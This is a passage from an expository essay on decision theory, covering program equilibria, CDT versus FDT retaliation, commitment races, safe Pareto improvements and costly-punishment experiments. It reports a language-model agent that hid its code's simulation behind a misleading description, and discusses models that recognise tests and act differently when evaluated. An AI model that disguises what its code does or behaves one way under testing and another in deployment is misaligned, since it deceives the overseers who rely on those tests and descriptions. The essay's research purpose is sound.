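This theorem, unlike Tennenholtz's, covers outcomes that require a shared lottery. In one example, two rivals get an average of 2 each if they fight over a prize. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. Tossing a coin to decide who gives way would give each an average of 5. Tennenholtz's programs randomize separately, so sometimes both fight or both give way, and the most they can get with equal payoffs is an average of 3.125 each. The devices avoid this by each submitting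 a random number between 0 and 1. The fractional part of the sum determines the result of the lottery, which neither player can bias.

Like the folk theorem for repeated games, this one allows extortion as well as deterrence. In the running game, both players could submit devices that specify a lottery in which, nine times out of ten, the challenger defects and the defender acquiesces. This lottery gives the defender −9 and the challenger 4.5. If the devices don't match, the challenger's defects and the defender's retaliates. A player who submitted a different device would therefore get at best −10 as the defender or 0 as the challenger, so this is also an equilibrium.

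### How much the challenger has to see

Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves.

Researchers have found two ways around this. One is for each program to search for a proof that the other will cooperate, and to defect if it finds none within a length limit. Two copies of such a program will both cooperate if the limit is high enough. This looks circular, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

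The other way is for each program to simulate the other and copy its action. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small chance of cooperating without running a simulation, which eventually ends the chain. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that this method works even on programs that are hard to interpret. A challenger in the running game could easily use it by running the defender's program once on the input "the challenger has defected" and checking the output.

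In practice, agents may see only part of each other's code or none of it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) model this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* by giving each program a set of probabilities about which program it faces. They say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always change what its program does without changing what the other player observes. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, programs that don't randomize can reach only outcomes that were already Nash equilibria of the original game.

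The threat to retaliate was part of a Nash equilibrium in the running game, so this theorem doesn't rule it out. But hidden changes undermine the threat. Suppose one challenger in a hundred defects whatever she sees. A defender that can secretly replace "retaliate" with "acquiesce" saves 4 units whenever it meets such a challenger, and loses nothing with the others because they can't see the change. A CDT defender will therefore make the replacement. The other challengers can work this out, so they defect as well.

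Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much visibility cooperation needs in a prisoner's dilemma. Using eight programs, they varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity a signal removes and the confidence threshold a program must reach before it cooperates. They then found the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. With an 80% threshold, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a 50% threshold, signals based on the opponent's behavior had to remove 14% of the uncertainty, and signals based on its text only 7%.

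The sharp thresholds come from one small set of programs, and the game has no costly retaliation. Defecting against a defector in a prisoner's dilemma immediately raises one's own payoff, so we can't infer from these results how much a challenger would have to see before she believed in a punishment that harms the punisher.

### When the challenger has an old copy

In a program game, a defender chooses its program before the challenger reads it, but a defender that is already running may not have that chance. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that someone predicting an AI may have obtained its source code long before the AI considers what to commit to.

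In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask whether a CDT agent that can rewrite its own code would fix this problem by itself. They imagine such an agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy, where mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection 1. Before it is copied, the agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. Once the copy exists, the agent wouldn't do this, even though its goals are the same, because rewriting itself no longer affects the copy.

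More generally, Soares and Fallenstein argue that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to follow whatever plan has the best effects from that moment on. The new version would do well against anyone who examines it after the rewrite, but still badly against anyone who predicts its behavior from information collected before then.

Their "Retro Blackmail" case shows how someone could exploit this. A researcher has a copy of an AI system's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. After he gets the code, but before he decides, the system can rewrite itself so that it would refuse. He takes this into account when he studies the code.

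A CDT system reasons that the researcher is studying its old copy, and that nothing it does now can change what that copy would do. If the old copy would rewrite itself to refuse payment, the researcher won't release the virus, whatever the system does now. If the old copy wouldn't rewrite itself, he will release the virus, and the system will then do better to pay $100 million than to lose $150 million. So the system doesn't rewrite itself, and the researcher, who can follow the same reasoning, releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein add that the system might even pay $49 million to prevent the rewrite, since it expects the rewrite to make it lose $50 million more.

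The same argument applies to retaliation. Take the earlier case of a challenger who copies the defender's program in May and predicts from that copy. In June, the defender can install the retaliating program, but she won't see whether it does:

| | The old copy would install it | The old copy would not |
|---|---|---|
| Defender installs it now | 0 | −14 |
| Defender doesn't install it | 0 | −10 |

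Under CDT, the defender can't affect which column it is in. Installing the program never helps and sometimes increases the loss by 4, so a CDT defender doesn't install it. The challenger predicts this, and the defender gets −10. An FDT defender notices that it and the old copy are making the same decision. That leaves only the top-left and bottom-right cells, and 0 is better than −10, so it installs the program.

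Soares and Fallenstein say that a version of CDT that chooses whole policies would refuse ordinary blackmail but would still pay in Retro Blackmail. It would pay because it doesn't account for the logical link between the agent and its old copy.

How much CDT can achieve therefore depends on when the agent plans. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) makes this point about a predictor that relies on a person's genes. No commitment the person makes after birth can causally affect the prediction, though in principle someone could have changed the genes beforehand. For software, the equivalent time is before anyone copies the code. A developer who follows CDT could then build an agent that retaliates, even though a CDT agent already in use wouldn't turn itself into one.

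### Committing without a separate step

An FDT defender doesn't need to install anything, because it already has what Topper calls "costless commitment." But this depends on the challenger predicting it accurately, which she may not be able to do even with its code. Anyone can see what the short program above does after a defection. An FDT agent would instead decide using a large model of the world, and the challenger would have to work out what it would decide. If she gets this right only 90% of the time but can read the short program without error, an FDT defender should also want to submit the short program, and be willing to give up as much as 1.4 units to do so.

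A causal reasoner can also commit with outside help, for example by signing a contract, putting money in escrow or using a smart contract. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain can inspect one another.

If the challenger's predictions are accurate enough, the advice for the defender is:

| What the challenger knows | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
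| She will read a program that the defender is about to choose and can't change later | submit the retaliating program | submit the retaliating program |
| She has read the defender's code, and the defender still decides for itself after a defection | acquiesce | retaliate |
| She predicts from an old copy, and the defender is considering a commitment now | don't commit | commit |
| She can't see anything that depends on how the defender would respond | acquiesce | acquiesce |

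Transparency therefore removes the disagreement only when the defender can still choose its program and the challenger reads it afterwards. In the two middle rows, the theories disagree even if the challenger knows the defender's code perfectly.

### Programs written by language models

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the programs in this field by hand. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests whether language models can play program games, which it calls open-source games.

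They first tested whether models can understand such programs. They collected 239 Python strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Both scores are well above the accuracy a challenger needs in the running game, but the test was easier in one respect, because the models didn't have to predict what the programs do after a defection, as a challenger must.

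Language models have since become much better at this kind of reasoning. Duclaux and colleagues use 159,000 lines of computer-checked proofs to establish how various programs behave when they interact, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of those lines.

In the main experiment, two agents, both running the model Kimi-K2, wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had 10 "meta-rounds," and in each of these the agents wrote new programs, which then played 10 rounds of a game. Before writing, an agent could see its opponent's previous program and the history of play. The programs could also read each other's current code while running. The researchers repeated every pairing 10 times and gave the agents one of three goals:

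- maximize your score
- maximize your score as cooperatively as possible
- maximize your score, using deception where it helps

They used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. In the Coin Game, players moved around a grid and gained 1 point for any coin they collected, but if a player took a coin of the other player's color, the other player lost 2 points.

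All three kinds of agent generally scored best when paired with a cooperative one. The other two kinds exploited cooperative agents to some extent, but the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents overall. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted to each other, since a GPT-4o judge classed only 9.9% of later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. They increasingly reacted to past play, as a player without access to the code would.

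In a smaller test, the researchers asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with opponents whose code looks similar. The programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves, although their two authors hadn't coordinated.

Readable code may still mislead. One deceptive agent planned a Coin Game program that would simulate the opponent's next move, and told the model writing the code to describe this as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic" and never to mention simulation. The resulting program had no comments, and its scoring routine had a neutral name. A careful reader could still see what the code did, but not from its names and descriptions alone.

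These results don't show whether language models would submit a program like the defender's. Neither game had a move that harms the opponent while lowering the player's own score in that round. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma raises a player's score in that round whatever the other side does, and taking the other player's coin earns a point. A program could lose overall by defecting for so long that it gave up later cooperation, but the researchers had no category for programs that did this. The agents also knew that their opponents would see their code before the next meta-round, which would give even a CDT agent a reason to write a program that punishes. A better test would use the payoffs of the running game and include some matches after which nobody will see the code again.

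### What a model's weights and prompt reveal

The agents in these experiments wrote short programs that anyone could read. When a language model makes the decisions, the equivalent of its code is its prompt and its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to the prompt. A challenger who has both can run the model, but she can't tell what it will do just by reading them. An instruction in the prompt to "retaliate against every defection" would be some evidence that the model will retaliate, but models don't always follow their instructions.

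She can instead give the model a made-up defection and see how it responds. Since its answers may vary, she should try this several times. If it retaliates in all of 20 independent trials, she can be 95% confident that it would retaliate at least 86% of the time in the same situation. A 38% chance of retaliation is enough to deter her.

Duclaux and colleagues note that a player tested on certain inputs can behave differently on all the others without anyone detecting it, so testing works only if the player can't distinguish tests from real encounters. They connect this to the problem of AI models that recognize when they are being evaluated. The challenger also has to know that she will face the same weights and prompt she tested, and that the operator won't change them.

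Suppose a model can tell a trial from the real encounter, and cares how the real encounter turns out. If it follows CDT, it will retaliate in the trial, because this causes the challenger to respect it later, and acquiesce if she defects in the real encounter. An FDT model would do the same if the challenger relies only on the trial. Her prediction then doesn't depend on how the model responds to a real defection, so it would lose 4 units by retaliating and deter nobody. A challenger who understood that the model acts differently in trials would ignore the trial.

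Even CDT can favor retaliating if the model can't tell whether it is in a trial or a real encounter. Retaliating in a trial saves the real defender at least 10 units, while retaliating in a real encounter loses 4 units. A CDT model should therefore retaliate whenever it puts the chance of being in a trial above 2/7, or about 29%.

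## When both sides reason functionally

In the FDT calculations so far, the challenger adjusts to the defender. But a challenger who also uses FDT will ask how the defender would act if her own decision procedure gave a different output. She may conclude that she should defect no matter what the defender threatens.

### Two firm policies that collide

Supporters of FDT credit its agents with refusing to give in to threats, as in mechanical blackmail, and with deterring wrongs because others expect them to retaliate. These strengths conflict when two FDT agents meet. To the challenger, the defender's policy of retaliating is itself a threat to harm them both unless she does what the defender wants, and it can't deter someone who ignores threats.

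Suppose the defender predicts what type of challenger it faces and picks its policy accordingly. If it expects her to heed threats, it will retaliate against a defection. If it expects her to defect regardless, it will acquiesce, since it would lose another 4 units by retaliating and still not deter her. The challenger learns the policy before she moves. Let *q* be the probability that the defender predicts her type correctly.

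- If she heeds threats, she gets 0 when the defender reads her correctly. When it wrongly expects her to defect regardless, it will acquiesce, so she defects and gets 5. Her average is 5(1 − *q*).
- If she ignores threats, she gets 5 when the defender reads her correctly and −8 when it doesn't. Her average is 13*q* − 8.

Ignoring threats is better for her when the accuracy *q* exceeds 13/18, or about 0.72. At 90% accuracy, ignoring them is worth 3.7 to her, compared with 0.5 for heeding them.

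Against a challenger who is 90% accurate, the defender calculated an expected payoff of −1.4 for retaliating and −9 for acquiescing. So both agents conclude that they should stand firm. If both do, the challenger defects and gets −8, and the defender retaliates and gets −14. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but each assumed that the other would adjust.

Gibbard's *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992) describes the same collision in the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed toward each other and each does best if only the other swerves. If each driver chooses as if he moved first and the other saw his move and made the best reply, both drive straight and crash. Gibbard calls this way of choosing "silly." It compares strategies by how well each does against the best reply to itself. Game theory's standard requirement is instead that a strategy do at least as well against the best reply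 to it as any alternative would do against that same reply.

In the running game, the silly requirement tells the defender to retaliate and the challenger to defect. The standard requirement allows two outcomes:

| Outcome | Why the defender doesn't switch | Why the challenger doesn't switch |
|---|---|---|
| Defender would retaliate, challenger respects | It gets 0 and never has to retaliate | Defecting would bring her −8 instead of 0 |
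| Challenger defects regardless, defender acquiesces | Retaliating would bring it −14 instead of −10 | Respecting would bring her 0 instead of 5 |

These are the game's two original Nash equilibria. Subgame perfection ruled out the first, but an FDT agent doesn't take the defection as settled, so it needs another way to choose between them.

### Why the formula doesn't choose

The FDT formula needs a graph showing what depends on what. If the challenger's policy depends on the defender's procedure, the defender should retaliate against defection, and the challenger will not defect. If the defender's policy depends on the challenger's, the challenger should defect despite any threat of retaliation, and the defender will acquiesce. When each predicts the other, the graph has a cycle, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule for that case.

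Two copies of a program in a prisoner's dilemma face the same decision, so there is only one output to choose. The defender and the challenger face different decisions, so even if they run the same program, they run it on different inputs. FDT doesn't say how the program's output for one input depends on its output for the other.

An example from Gibbard helps show when one agent's prediction depends on another's choice. A man has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only if he marks the correct total on a multiple-choice test. He knows he is good at arithmetic, so he can infer that if he is going to mark $130, then $130 is correct. But marking $130 wouldn't make it correct. Similarly, a challenger who believes that both agents are rational can infer that the defender expects whatever she is going to do, but it doesn't follow that the defender would have expected something else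 if she had chosen differently. That does follow if the defender predicts her by running her program, but not if it relies on a general theory of how rational agents behave.

A defender that meets a challenger who defects regardless also needs to know why she does. If she steals for fun, no policy of the defender's would have changed her. If she made herself stubborn because she expected defenders to give way, a policy of retaliating even against stubborn challengers might have stopped her. Let *k* be the share of stubborn challengers who would have respected a defender with that policy. As before, retaliating against them all is worthwhile if *k* exceeds 2/7, or about 29%.

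The challenger can reason the same way about defenders that always retaliate. Let *h* be the share of them that would have acquiesced if they had expected her to defect regardless. Defecting against them all averages 5*h* − 8(1 − *h*), which is above 0 if *h* exceeds 8/13, or about 62%. Her threshold is higher than the defender's because she risks 8 units to gain 5, while the defender risks 4 to save 10. The payoffs therefore favor the defender, but the two will still fight if, for example, the defender estimates *k* at 50% and the challenger estimates *h* at 70%.

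### Is it deterrence or extortion?

The conflict would disappear if all FDT agents complied with threats that deter wrongs and ignored threats that extort. They would need a test to tell the two apart, and both sides would have to get the same answer from it.

One possible test for extortion is to consider what each side would do if threats were impossible. This works for blackmail, because without the threat the victim would keep the $1,000 and the information would stay private, so the blackmailer is using the threat to get something extra. But the test gives the wrong answer in the running game. If the defender couldn't threaten retaliation, the challenger would defect and get 5. The threat reduces her payoff to 0, so by this test the defender is the extortionist.

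A better approach here is to compare each outcome with what would happen if the two had never met. Both would get 0, so the challenger does wrong by pushing the defender below that level. But this judgment depends on who owns what, which the payoffs don't show. Suppose the "defender" is a squatter in the challenger's house, "defecting" means moving back in, and "retaliating" means burning the house down. The payoffs could be the same, yet most people would now call the threat extortion. Sometimes there is also no undisturbed state to compare with. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) imagine two countries that both claim a seaway newly opened by melting ice, most of which neither had owned before.

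A different test counts a demand as extortion if it exceeds a fair share of what the two sides could gain together, but there are several reasonable definitions of fairness. Suppose two agents can divide 10 units but get nothing if they disagree, and the second has no use for more than 6. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains and gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain, so the first gets 6.25 and the second 3.75. If the first agent insists on 6.25 and the second on 5, each will think it is resisting extortion.

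### Doing at least as well as a rock

Yudkowsky has suggested a test that doesn't mention fairness. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, a LessWrong post from May 2025, quotes his claim that a rational agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock. If it would do worse, it should act like a rock instead. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent gains from being able to respond to offers that benefit both sides, but not from being able to respond to threats.

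His example adds a third option to a prisoner's dilemma between players who can read each other's code. Either player can press "Nuke," which gives both −100. The other payoffs can be the usual 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player. A bully can threaten to nuke anyone who doesn't cooperate, while planning to defect against anyone who does. An older post, *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which credits its method to Yudkowsky, calls this policy "nuclear blackmail."

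A victim who gives in gets 0. A rock that always defects can't give in, so threatening it is pointless. The bully should simply defect, and the rock gets 1. By Yudkowsky's test, the victim should therefore act like the rock.

The 2025 post replies that a bully might have a good reason to nuke rocks, because its other victims would turn themselves into rocks if it spared them. Nuking a rock lowers the bully's payoff by 101 units, from 1 to −100. Each victim who surrenders gives the bully 4 units more than mutual defection would, so the policy benefits the bully if it secures at least 26 surrenders for every rock nuked. The bully has also become a kind of rock that always makes the same threat. A victim should refuse to surrender only if the chance of being nuked is below 1/101, or about 1%.

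Yudkowsky makes an exception for opponents who want to punish particular decision procedures and will accept a loss to do so. But this bully profits from making an example of rocks, so it doesn't need any special hatred of them. It reasons the same way as a defender that retaliates to protect its reputation. Whether the bully profits depends on how many victims surrender. If most surrender, bullies do well and the few who refuse suffer, but nobody has a reason to become a bully if everyone refuses. FDT doesn't determine which of these populations an agent should expect to be in.

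The rock test can't satisfy both sides of the running game either. If each agent would give way to a rock, a challenger could get 5 by acting like a rock, and a defender could get 0 by doing the same. No outcome gives them both that much.

Derek Parfit considered a similar recommendation in 1984. He thought that if people couldn't hide their characters, each would probably do best to become someone who keeps promises and always ignores threats. But he denied that this makes it rational to ignore a threat once someone has made it. In his example, a man enslaved by a neighbor with a bomb frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer. The neighbor later forgets this and demands a coconut. The man refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit also noted that some threats are defensive, and these would stop working in a population that ignored all threats.

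### Refusing just often enough

Yudkowsky's more detailed proposal is to give in to unfair demands sometimes, but not often enough to make them worthwhile. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a way to split $10 and a responder accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, both get nothing. Following this policy, a responder who thinks an even split is fair accepts an offer of $4 with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 when she accepts, so he averages slightly less than the $5 he could have had by making a fair offer.

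| Offer to the responder | Proposer keeps | Responder accepts just under | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83% | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 62.5% | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 56% | $0.56 |

A responder who always rejected these offers would also remove the incentive to make them, but would get nothing whenever someone made one anyway. The gradual policy makes small disagreements about fairness much less costly. If the proposer believes he deserves $6, the two together lose about $1.67 on average, rather than the whole $10. Large disagreements are still costly, because a responder who thinks she deserves $9 would accept an offer of $1 only about 11% of the time.

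In the running game, this method leads to Schelling's fractional threat, in which the defender retaliates just over 5/13 of the time. If the challenger defects anyway, the defender averages about −11.5 instead of −14.

Against a proposer who will offer $4 whatever happens, the responder still loses money by following the policy, getting only $3.33 instead of the $4 she would get by always accepting. She gains from the policy only if it leads more than 40% of the proposers who would otherwise offer $4 to offer $5. If she always rejected unfair offers, that share would have to exceed 80%.

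A proposer can also use the method against the responder. He could study her idea of a fair split and make his offers worse the further it is from his own, so that she would do best by adopting his idea of fairness. Each policy is meant to influence an opponent who adapts to it. The method reduces the losses when the two policies conflict, but it doesn't establish whose idea of fairness should prevail.

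### Racing to commit

If agents adapt to the commitments they learn about, each has a reason to commit before learning what the others have committed to. Daniel Kokotajlo describes this danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that look only at the consequences of their acts and don't care how a situation arose. He calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other will then swerve.

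Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has already learned about the other when it commits, which may differ from the order in time. In the running example, a defender that works out that the challenger will defect regardless has reason to acquiesce, and gets −10. It might have got 0 by committing to retaliate before thinking about the challenger. The challenger has the same reason to commit before thinking about the defender. If both do this, the defender gets −14 and the challenger gets −8.

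Kokotajlo worries that agents will make commitments before they have thought enough to make good ones. In his example, two advanced AI systems each resolve to punish bullying. One considers any demand beyond the Nash solution to be bullying, while the other sets the limit at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into a war. He expects such commitments to be easier for AI than for people, since an AI can alter its own code, while few people can make an unbreakable vow at will. He isn't certain the problem is serious, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on it.

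Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Under his policy, someone who demands $6 of the $10 gets it slightly less than 5/6 of the time, whether they committed to the demand yesterday or a century ago. If everyone used this policy with the same standard of fairness, committing early would gain nothing.

Kokotajlo agreed that sufficiently rational agents would probably manage this, but he wasn't confident that the AI systems people actually build would. They might start with something like CDT and make bad commitments before they adopted something better. Wei Dai was more doubtful. He had been thinking about the problem since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky accepted that he had described properties a solution should have but hadn't derived a solution from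 first principles.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but thinks the usual arguments for this are overconfident.

An agent can also defend itself by refusing to learn what the other has committed to. In a game of chicken, a driver who wears a blindfold can't see that the other driver has thrown out his steering wheel, so there is no point in throwing it out. Likewise, a challenger could avoid learning anything about the defender. If her choice doesn't depend on the defender's policy, FDT gives the defender no reason to retaliate, and she gets 5. The defender could respond by retaliating against anyone who deliberately avoids this information, to try to discourage others from doing the same. That works only if challengers foresee the retaliation when they decide whether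 to look, so the two sides are again competing over who adapts to whom.

### What updateless choice leaves open

An updateless agent keeps to the policy that looks best given its starting beliefs, so it has no reason to avoid information, and an opponent can't pressure it by letting it discover a commitment. The researcher Martín Soto argues that this doesn't end commitment races, because the result now depends on the agents' starting beliefs.

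Suppose an updateless defender initially believes that 10% of challengers defect regardless of threats and the rest heed them. Always retaliating has an expected value of −1.4, compared with −10 for acquiescing, so the defender adopts a policy of always retaliating. An updateless challenger initially believes that 20% of defenders always retaliate and the rest give way to anyone who defects regardless of threats. Always defecting has an expected value of 2.4, compared with 0 for heeding threats, so the challenger adopts a policy of always defecting. Even if each learns when they meet that the other is the rarer type, neither changes its policy, and the defender gets −14 and the challenger −8. If either had updated, it would have given way and avoided the fight.

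Soto sees this as a trade-off that every agent faces. Others can exploit an agent's willingness to change its policy in response to new information. Refusing to adapt makes the agent harder to exploit, but it may leave the agent stuck forever with a mistake it could have corrected.

An updateless agent can choose a policy of learning and adapting, but only if that policy seems best given its starting beliefs. An agent that starts out believing that most others are studying it and will give way has reason to be stubborn from the outset. An agent's starting beliefs may also leave out possibilities that turn out to matter, especially when many other agents are making policies of their own. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent agents will very probably avoid these problems. Soto doubts it because he sees no reason why they should all start with compatible beliefs or ideas of fairness.

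### Making failed threats less destructive

Agents that can't agree on who should give way may still be able to agree to make fights less damaging. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the way agents interact that leaves each of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have acted. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties about to fight over territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

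Sauerberg and Oesterheld work this out for the seaway dispute. If both countries send their navies, each gets −10. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If neither does, they share control and get 2 each. The countries agree to announce their moves in a "token game" instead of making them, and to carry out a prearranged plan for each pair of announcements. The plans turn every payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2, so −10 becomes −4 (the paper prints −5.5, apparently a slip), 0 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3.2, and 5 stays the same. The differences between payoffs keep the same proportions, so each country has the same reasons to announce that it will send its navy as it had to send it. Whatever they announce, neither does worse than if both had actually made those moves.

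Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, prove when such arrangements exist if the players can also make payments to each other. The running game meets their conditions, and the best arrangement of this kind halves the defender's losses:

| Announcements | Original payoffs (defender, challenger) | New payoffs (defender, challenger) |
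|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Defect, acquiesce | −10, 5 | −5, 5 |
| Defect, retaliate | −14, −8 | −7, −8 |

If the agents announce "defect" and "acquiesce," the challenger takes nothing and the defender pays her 5. If they announce "defect" and "retaliate," a lottery makes them carry out the real defection and retaliation about 68% of the time, and the challenger also pays the defender about 2.5. Retaliating now leaves the defender 2 units worse off than acquiescing, instead of 4, but avoiding a defection saves it only 5 instead of 10. The challenger's payoffs haven't changed, so the threat deters her as well as before. The arrangement doesn't settle whether the challenger should respect the defender or the defender should acquiesce.

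The 2026 paper also tested several kinds of arrangement on randomly generated two-player games, with 50,000 games for each size from 3 to 9 actions per player. Combining token games with payments greatly increased how often a safe improvement existed and how much the players gained. But many games have more than one safe improvement, and the players may disagree about which to use. Allowing payments tended to make that disagreement harder to resolve, because the players could bargain over how to divide the gains.

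DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial answer for agents that can read each other's code. Their programs first work out what would happen by default, then renegotiate if both sides could do better. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player is willing to renegotiate far enough to guarantee everyone at least the worst payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. In the running game, these minimums are −10 for the defender and 0 for the challenger, compared with −14 and −8 if they fight.

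However, this guarantee could weaken deterrence. A challenger who knows that a fight will end in renegotiation no longer risks −8 by defecting, and she might still get 5. The theorem assumes that players don't expect others to exploit their willingness to renegotiate, which is doubtful when the purpose of a threat is to influence the other side's policy. The halved-loss arrangement avoids this problem because it leaves the challenger's punishment at −8.

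The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, values safe Pareto improvements because they can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement about what is fair (*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, 2026). But it warns that agents may not adopt them. An AI system, or the people overseeing it, could first lock in a commitment that rules them out.

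## Why people punish at a cost: experiments and evolutionary models

Many people will pay to hurt someone who has wronged them, even if they will never meet that person again. They act much as a defender following functional decision theory (FDT) would, though few of them have heard of the theory. Economists have run many experiments to find out why people punish in this way.

### Paying to punish strangers

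Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the best-known of these experiments in 2002. It used a public goods game, in which group members decide separately how much to contribute to a common project. Each of four members starts with 20 units, and every unit contributed pays 0.4 units to each of the four. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 units for each unit contributed, while the other three together gain 1.2. If everyone contributes everything, each member ends up with 32 units, compared with 20 if no one contributes, but any one of them would earn more by contributing nothing.

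In one condition, members then learned what the others had contributed and could pay 1 unit to take 3 units from any of them. People punished even though the groups changed after every round, so a punisher couldn't expect to benefit if a low contributor behaved better afterward. Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook figure that uses the experiment's data, shows contributions rising from round to round when members could punish and falling when they couldn't. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had already found that the further members fell below the group's standard, the more others punished them.

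A punisher might still hope to benefit, perhaps because the low contributor could reform and set off a general improvement, or because the punisher hasn't grasped that the encounter is a one-off. Fudenberg and Pathak (2010), in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, tested these explanations with 132 people who played nearly the same game. In some sessions, players learned after every round how much punishment they had received. In others, they learned only the total after ten rounds, so punishing someone couldn't change that person's behavior during those rounds.

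The share of players who punished someone in a given round was about 12 percentage points higher when punishment was hidden than when players could see it at once. Players also contributed more when it was hidden, 60–65% of their units compared with 35–45%. Some of that gap may be due to chance, since it was already there in the first round and only two of the six sessions used visible punishment. But hiding punishment didn't reduce it, which counts against the idea that people punish mainly to teach others to behave differently.

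Fudenberg and Pathak take this result as support for the view that people enjoy punishing. They suggest that players kept contributing because they correctly expected low contributors to be punished.

### Who gains from punishing?

Even if people enjoy punishing, they may lose money by it. In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. Cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the partner 2 or 3 units, depending on the session. Defecting earned the player 1 unit and cost the partner 1. In half the sessions, players could also punish, which cost 1 unit and took 4 from the partner. Punishing instead of defecting therefore left the player 2 units worse off and the partner 3.

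The option to punish raised the share of cooperative choices from 21% to 52% when cooperation gave the partner 2 units, and from 43% to 60% when it gave 3. But average earnings didn't change significantly, and the people who punished most tended to earn least. In the 2-unit sessions, none of the top five earners ever used the punishment option. High earners tended to respond to defection by defecting, which punished the partner at no net cost to themselves.

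*When Punishment Pays* objects that these results depend on the setup. Two players can already sustain cooperation by answering defection with defection, so costly punishment adds little. In a larger group, a member who stops contributing hurts everyone, including those who did their share. Costly punishment is useful there because it can target only the offender.

The experiment also provides little evidence on whether people benefit from being *known* for retaliating. Players met new partners who knew nothing about their past, so a player who always punished defection couldn't use that record to deter a new partner. Any fear of punishment protected everyone in the session, including those who never punished.

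People sometimes also punish others who have done nothing wrong. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008, *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*) ran the public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 places, keeping each group together for ten rounds. Players in Boston spent an average of 2.74 units punishing someone who had contributed at least 11 units less than they had, and rarely punished anyone who had contributed at least as much as they had. In some other places, players punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. Average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of players' units across the 16 places, and were lower where players punished high contributors more.

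Revenge was one likely reason players punished high contributors. After being punished in one round, players were more likely to punish high contributors in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but high contributors were the obvious suspects. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *公共財ゲームにおけるピア・ツー・ピアの罰則と反撃の動機*, had teams of three make these decisions and analyzed their chat logs. Negative emotions about low contributions prompted most of the original punishment, while negative emotions about being punished prompted the counterattacks.

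### How anger can make a threat credible

Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, a working draft, give a precise account of how anger could support a threat. They define a player's frustration as the gap between the payoff he expected and the best payoff he can still get. A frustrated player wants to reduce the other player's payoff:

utility = own money − θ × frustration × other player's money

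Here θ measures how prone the player is to anger. In one of their games, the challenger can share, which gives her $7 and the defender $13. If she grabs instead, the defender can accept, which gives her $17 and him $3, or punish, which leaves both with nothing.

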